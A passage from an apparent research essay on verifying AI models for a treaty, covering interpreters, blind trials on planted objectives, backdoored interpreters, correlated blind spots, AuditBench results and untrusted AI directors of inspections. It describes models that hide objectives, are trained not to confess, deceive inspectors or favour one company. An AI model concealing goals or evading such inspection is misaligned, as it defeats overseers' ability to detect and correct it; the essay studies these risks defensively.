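The starting weights are harder to check. An activation oracle begins as a chat model, which the host state may also have built. To rule out a flaw in that model, the inspecting state would have to repeat its whole training, at far greater expense. It would then have to check any AI systems that helped produce the training data, because Thompson's problem applies to them too.

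Repeating the training also can't reveal an honest mistake. The Taboo oracles got their blind spots from an ordinary recipe, and anyone who followed it would probably get the same ones. Wheeler acknowledges a similar limit for compilers. A match shows that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source code, but that code may itself be harmful. For a neural network, the equivalent of reading the source code would be looking through a million training examples and guessing what the network would learn from them.

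The method adds little confidence unless the second compiler is substantially different from the first. Wheeler describes a test on a small compiler called GNU Mes, which its developers rebuilt on three operating systems, getting identical bits each time. But all three systems used versions of the same compiler, GCC, and shared many other components, so Wheeler thinks the test added only limited confidence. Two interpreters from the same family of base models would likewise offer only limited reassurance about each other.

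Linear probes are much harder to tamper with, because some standard ways of fitting them have a single best solution, whatever the starting point. If two states agree on the examples and the method, each can fit the probe on an ordinary computer and should get the same numbers, apart from rounding. A dishonest builder could then interfere only through the choice of examples, which both sides can inspect.

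### Blind trials on planted objectives

An inspecting state can also test the finished interpreter in a blind trial. The inspecting state trains known objectives into some models but not others, then has the interpreter read all of them. The host state doesn't learn which models are which until the trial ends. Harack and colleagues recommend building the tools for such tests openly but keeping the test content secret, since a host that knows the content can prepare for it.

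A blind trial would have exposed the Taboo oracles' blind spots if it had included the right words. Suppose that an interpreter misses one out of 50 kinds of objective and always finds the other 49. A trial that plants 10 different kinds, picked at random, has a

10 / 50 = 20%

chance of including the one it misses. The other 80% of the time, the interpreter gets a perfect score. Planting each of the 10 kinds a hundred times wouldn't improve the odds at all, so an inspecting state should use as many different kinds as it can think of.

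The trial would also need the host's model, or a closely related one, because an interpreter trained to read one network's internal representations may not be able to read another's. The inspecting state's engineers would have to retrain copies of that model without letting the host see what they planted and without taking the weights with them. This would be an unusual request to make of a rival, but a jointly guarded site could make it possible.

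Blind trials are least useful against a deliberate backdoor. The inspecting state doesn't have the key, so none of its planted models would trigger the backdoor, and the interpreter could find every planted objective. Under the black-box theorem, testing more models wouldn't help. A blind trial is therefore a good way to look for accidental blind spots, but a perfect score is weak evidence that the host built the interpreter honestly.

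### How much several readers help

If one interpreter might be flawed, an inspecting state could use three. Suppose that each reader misses 20% of hidden objectives. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same objective is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Harack and colleagues do a similar calculation for verification in general, and they make the same assumption that each check fails independently.

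Now suppose that half of each reader's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. The three then miss 10% of hidden objectives together. On the remaining 90%, each reader misses just enough to bring its own total to 20%, which is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. The chance that all three miss is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

So the three readers together are about 13 times as likely to miss an objective as they would be if they were independent, although each one is exactly as accurate as before. Adding more readers makes almost no difference:

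| Share of each reader's misses that come from the common blind spot | All of 3 readers miss | All of 10 readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Three readers fail together twice as often as independent readers would, even when only one miss in 20 comes from their shared blind spot.

An inspecting state can estimate how much the readers' misses overlap by giving all the readers the same blind trial and counting how often they fail together. With 1,000 planted objectives, it should expect about 8 joint misses if the readers are independent and about 101 if half of their misses are shared. The estimate covers only the kinds of objective that the state thought to plant, so the count wouldn't reflect blind spots for other kinds.

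Using different builders would remove some of the overlap. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for monitoring networks in data centres, with one device from the host state, one from the inspecting state and one from a credible third party, and an automatic alert whenever the devices' outputs differ. A treaty could use three interpreters in the same way, and a backdoor in the host's interpreter would then make its output differ from the other two. But if all three builders started from the host's base model, a gap in that model could still cause all three interpreters to miss the same thing.

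The source of the training activations also matters and is easier to change. Every oracle in the Taboo study started from Qwen3-8B. Training on activations from the original model, instead of a model with the same secret as the target, raised exact recovery of the secret from 35% to 94%. An inspecting state could therefore train several oracles on activations from different versions of the host's model, and remove one kind of shared blind spot without another base model.

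A reader from an unrelated base model would probably be less accurate, but it might still be the best one to add. Suppose the state already has the three readers that share half their misses, and it adds a fourth, from an unrelated model, that misses 40% of hidden objectives. If the fourth reader's misses are independent of the others', the chance that every reader misses a hidden objective falls from about 10% to about 4%. A fourth reader with the same blind spot as the first three would leave that chance at about 10%, even if it missed only 20% of hidden objectives overall.

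## What a single-task interpreter fails to look for

The interpreters in that calculation could all be honest, accurate and independent and still miss an objective that nobody asked them about. A single-task interpreter answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the model aims to copy itself out of its data centre or to disable a power grid. If the model's aim is to mislead its operators about a rival's troop movements, the interpreter can correctly answer "no" to every question.

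### How much a clean report lowers the risk

Suppose an inspecting state starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has a forbidden objective. Its interpreter never raises a false alarm, and it detects 90% of the objectives that its questions cover. If the questions cover every objective, the interpreter wrongly clears 10% of the models that have one. After a clean report, the chance that the model has a forbidden objective is

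(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the questions cover only half of the objectives, the interpreter detects 45% of them and misses 55%. The chance is then

(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12%

A more accurate interpreter would hardly improve on this, as the table shows:

| Share of objectives covered | Risk after a clean report, 90% detection | Risk after a clean report, perfect detection |
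|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 12% | 11% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| All | 2.4% | 0% |

"Half of the objectives" here means half by probability, not by number. No inspecting state can measure that share, because it would have to know the probability of objectives nobody has thought of. The share also depends on what the host state knows. If the host state has seen the list of permitted questions and plants an objective, it will choose one the questions don't cover. A clean report then leaves the risk at 20%. This is a serious drawback of disclosing the questions, but the host state will probably demand disclosure to protect its secrets.

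### Longer lists and broader questions

Adding questions raises coverage, but every question is another chance of a false alarm. If an interpreter wrongly answers "yes" 3% of the time, and its errors are independent, a list of 100 questions produces at least one false alarm on

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of honest models. To keep that figure down to 5%, the error rate on each question would have to be about 0.05%.

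Asking one broad question about a model might reveal more than asking many specific ones. *Telling FIBS* trained probes only to detect when a model says something it believes to be false, using 163,016 conversations in which the text itself, or common knowledge, showed whether a statement was false. It then tested them on two models that denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was honest. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

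An inspector could therefore ask a model whether it has any undisclosed aim, and use the probe to judge the answer. That would cover objectives nobody has listed, as long as the model believes it has them. But the denials in the test were about a particular goal, and a vaguer question might work less well. The probes also aren't meant to catch statements that are misleading but true. A model that favours one arms supplier out of something like habit could honestly deny having a hidden aim.

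Inspectors can also ask an activation oracle an open question, such as Karvonen and colleagues' example, "What is this model's hidden goal?" But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles and found many answers too vague to be proved wrong. When the experimenters asked for more specific answers, the oracles gave confident but made-up ones.

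### Which answers to check first

An inspector with many doubtful answers needs to know which to check first. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures how well an oracle's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tests used the game Taboo, with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. In one method, the oracle answered freely 20 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In another, it scored each of the 20 possible words.

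The ranking columns below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Pure guessing would score 50%.

| Oracle's base model | Right, answering freely | Ranking, answering freely | Right, scoring the list | Ranking, scoring the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 83% | 65% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 85% | 53% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 72% | 59% | 92% |
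| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 89% | 55% | 96% |

Torrielli and colleagues consider the case with no list and no labelled examples the hardest and the most important for auditing, because someone looking for a hidden objective has neither. The results in the free-answer columns are fairly encouraging for this case. Even the weakest oracle's confidence is useful for deciding which answers to check by hand.

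The list still makes a large difference. Almost every wrong free answer named none of the 20 words on it, and the oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Even when none of the 20 free samples contained the secret word, scoring each word on the list found it about one time in four. The oracle had some information about the word but didn't produce the word unless the experimenters supplied it first.

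Real inspections would be harder than the free-answer test. The scoring software found the answer in each reply by searching for the 20 candidate words, which an inspector who doesn't know the candidates can't do. The question also specified that there was a secret and that it was a word.

### Where the interpreter reads

What an interpreter finds depends on which layers it reads as well as on the questions asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that, for six Taboo models with secret words including "snow" and "moon", the autoencoder recovered the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. A version that received 28 layers at once recovered more of these words.

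When the experimenters averaged activations over longer stretches of text, the autoencoder got worse at finding the secret word, which it mentioned mostly at the start of the model's reply. But it got better at noticing that a model had invented a fact, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. A treaty that specified one layer and one token position would therefore also determine which kinds of secret the interpreter could find, and the negotiators might not realise it.

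### Reading without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had inferred from flimsy cues that the user was a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

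Their audit of the deliberately biased Claude Haiku 3.5 tested this kind of reading more systematically. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. An agent succeeded only if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in the systems that score AI answers; listing the habits wasn't enough.

Agents could succeed with only conversation and the autoencoder. A typical agent asked for a recipe, noticed unexpected chocolate in the reply, and ran the autoencoder over it. Some of the descriptions called the chocolate an instance of a known bias in scoring systems. The agent had no access to the model's training data. The autoencoder's own training text didn't include the invented documents about these biases, though the autoencoder started as a copy of the model.

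Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, did not reliably help, whatever other tools they were combined with. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into "features" from a dictionary. The dictionary is a kind of fixed list, though it was learned in training and not written by a person. The one in this audit had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. In earlier work on the same model, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that was trained on the invented documents and failed with one that wasn't.

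The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it. It did not significantly raise the number of separate habits they found. For a treaty that bans objectives, identifying motives is probably more valuable than finding more habits. But the agents usually had to provoke an odd habit first, and a scheming model might not show one.

Other methods also work without a question, by looking for whatever is unusual about a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a panel of reference models and examines the features that the panel can't account for. The experimenters planted three objectives, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Among the unexplained features, those that corresponded to the planted objectives were, on average, 5 to 22 times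 as active on text that showed the objective as on ordinary text. This was an easier test than a real inspection, because the experimenters knew which text showed the objective and used that text to rank the features.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead retrains a small part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours without the experimenters needing to know the triggers. An inspecting state would need the host's permission to retrain the host's model.

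A single-task interpreter doesn't have to work from a list of questions. Methods that work without one widen the search, but they return many descriptions or differences, most of them harmless, and someone has to decide which to pursue.

### Good tools can fail in an agent's hands

*AuditBench*, a benchmark from February 2026, tested how well an AI agent does that job. It used 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a slight preference for Russia's interests. The versions cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them (example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour) and two ways of training the model not to confess.

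The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one further tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. These are some of the results:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text fragments for the inspected model to continue | 58.0% |
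| A helper model sets up many chats in which the inspected model writes the *user's* message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many prompts along with the first words of each reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles did particularly well on one of these models, which opposed AI regulation. With them, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, up from 1. But on models with the stronger training against confessing, agents did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with tools that look inside than without them.

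The team also tested each tool by itself, for instance by giving its output straight to a language model and asking what the hidden behaviour was. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent, and the paper calls the difference a "tool-to-agent gap". It suggests three reasons:

- Agents neglected the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.
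- Noise distracted them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.
- They had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more and more peppy as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described exactly this, and the agents took it for flattery.

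Petri also shows the coverage problem. Its 106 prepared scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With its transcripts, agents detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a model's concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the *AuditBench* team thinks the difference between well and badly packaged tools may narrow as agents improve. The more lasting problem is that success depends on how readily the model discloses its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its planted bias and how often agents found the bias without examining the model's internals. A host state with something to hide would train its model not to disclose it. Tools that read internals should matter more in that case, and *Pando* (2026) has some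 evidence that they do. Simple prompting did at least as well as every internal method when models explained their decisions truthfully, but some internal methods had an advantage when the models gave no explanation or a misleading one.

### Planted objectives may be easier to read than natural ones

All of these benchmarks use planted behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours nobody had planted. They gave an agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change what the inspected model did. The agent could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved the agent's predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The result held for two inspected models and for agents from three companies.

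The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Planted objectives are easier to detect because they tend to show up as something out of place, such as the word "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it. An objective that arose in ordinary training might not stand out, so interpreters may find it less often than the success rates in the audits above suggest.

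Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that these tools have been shown to be a useful source of ideas. In the four published case studies from the natural language autoencoder work, including the one about Russian, they found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This objection is weaker for inspections, because a scheming model may show no strange behaviour for inspectors to describe.

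### Following leads is what agents do

The same paper describes an agent that finds behaviours nobody had listed. It reads 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. To test whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were the cause, the agent renamed them "a" and "b", and the error then appeared in only one of 30 responses. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

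*AuditBench* describes a similar case. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered this. When the model had to write the user's messages, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

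A fixed list would have needed a question about favouritism toward one particular company. If there are 100 possible topics with 100 possible triggers each, a list has to cover all 10,000 combinations. An investigator who can tell which topic is suspicious needs at most 100 questions to find it and 100 more to find the trigger. But the second hundred depend on the answers to the first, so the investigator has to remember what it has found and act on it. A short-sighted, goalless, single-task interpreter lacks those abilities.

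The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that advanced AI could resemble Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive. One of Gwern's two objections is economic. If people take nine hours to review what an AI does in one, even an infinitely fast AI shortens the job only from ten hours to nine, so competitors will be tempted to skip the review.

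The other objection is that agents are better even at pure inference, because they can choose what to examine. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop early, while a fixed trial has to run to the end. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no actions.

The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also concerns the agent's ability, not its honesty. An agent may be better at finding a hidden objective without being more likely to report it, and in an inspection reporting matters as much as finding.

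The economic pressure to replace a tool with an agent should be weaker under a treaty than in a market. A company can switch whenever it likes, but two states that have jointly approved an interpreter would have to renegotiate. The host state would also object, since an agent that chooses its own questions can learn more secrets. The inspecting state could still take the interpreter's answers home and let an agent search them, but the agent would lose most of its advantage because it couldn't ask follow-up questions.

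*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool might itself recommend the change from tool to agent. If asked for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources, it may count itself among them. An interpreter that only describes activations produces no plans, so this worry applies instead to whatever decides where it looks next.

### Narrow interpreters with an untrusted director

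A state could split the work. Narrow interpreters would do all the reading, and a *director* would choose what they read and which leads to follow. A human director would raise little concern about trust but would have too much to read. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate about 500 tokens for each activation. For a 10,000-token conversation, that is 5 million tokens from a single layer, or roughly 3.75 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 250 hours to read them.

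An AI agent could direct the search much faster, and the successful audits of Claude Haiku 3.5 worked roughly this way. The inspecting state would have no more reason to trust this agent than any other general-purpose AI, but the agent's position limits the harm it can do. If software records every question and answer, inspectors can repeat any reading that supports a finding, and can often test the finding on the model itself, so an objective the agent invented would mostly waste their time. The main danger is that the agent asks questions that reveal little or drops a promising lead, because the log can still look much like that of a thorough search.

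A mandatory list of questions would limit this danger. Suppose the list covers half of all objectives, an honest director's search would raise that to 80%, and detection is 90% as before. After a clean report, the risk is

- 12% if the director does nothing useful;
- 6.5% if the director is honest;
- about 8% if there is a 30% chance that the director would help to hide an objective.

So even a rather suspect director is worth having, as long as it can add to the list but not remove anything from it. Several independent directors would be better, since one honest director is enough to expose an objective that the others ignore.

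This arrangement has two weaknesses that the figures don't reflect. The director reads what the interpreters write, so misleading activations can mislead it too. The host state also loses the protection of a fixed list, so it would probably insist that the director run at a jointly guarded site and that only confirmed findings leave the site.

### Short-sighted parts in a far-sighted whole

The director could perhaps lack long-term goals too, so that no part of the system had any. AI safety researchers disagree about whether that would achieve anything.

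Sceptics argue that the task itself requires long-term planning. A system that designs a machine to run for days in the physical world has to reason about what will happen over those days. This is true even if the system is made of short-sighted parts, just as a computer can plan ahead though its transistors can't. If the whole system produces plans that succeed, something in it is planning, and that brings the usual dangers.

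Defenders of short-sighted systems reply that what a system reasons about is separate from what it wants. A system could want only to give the answer that some trustworthy process would give. They often use the example of a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody could run this process, but an AI might learn to predict its answers. It would think hard about the distant future whenever the process would, without caring how that future turns out.

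The sceptics answer that deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so an imitation good enough to plan usefully would also copy any deception. The defenders agree that imitating a deceptive process yields deception, and propose to imitate only processes that aren't deceptive. The sceptics reply that real imitations are imperfect, and that the errors become dangerous when the system does vast amounts of work.

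Directing an inspection takes far less foresight than the examples in this dispute do. The director chooses which of a few hundred readings to take next, over days or weeks. Much of the plan can be kept in a written log, where people can see why each question followed the last. If a fixed rule directs the inspection, such as "if any answer about finance is suspicious, ask these 40 questions", the foresight comes from the people who wrote the rule, but it can only choose among follow-up questions that somebody prepared.

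A learned director could go further. MONA, which rewards each step for how promising it looks to an overseer beforehand, would suit the task quite well. The director would learn to pick questions that an experienced human auditor would approve of, and would gain nothing from a long scheme of its own. But it would also learn to avoid questions that seem pointless to the auditor, and these might include questions that lead toward an objective nobody has imagined.
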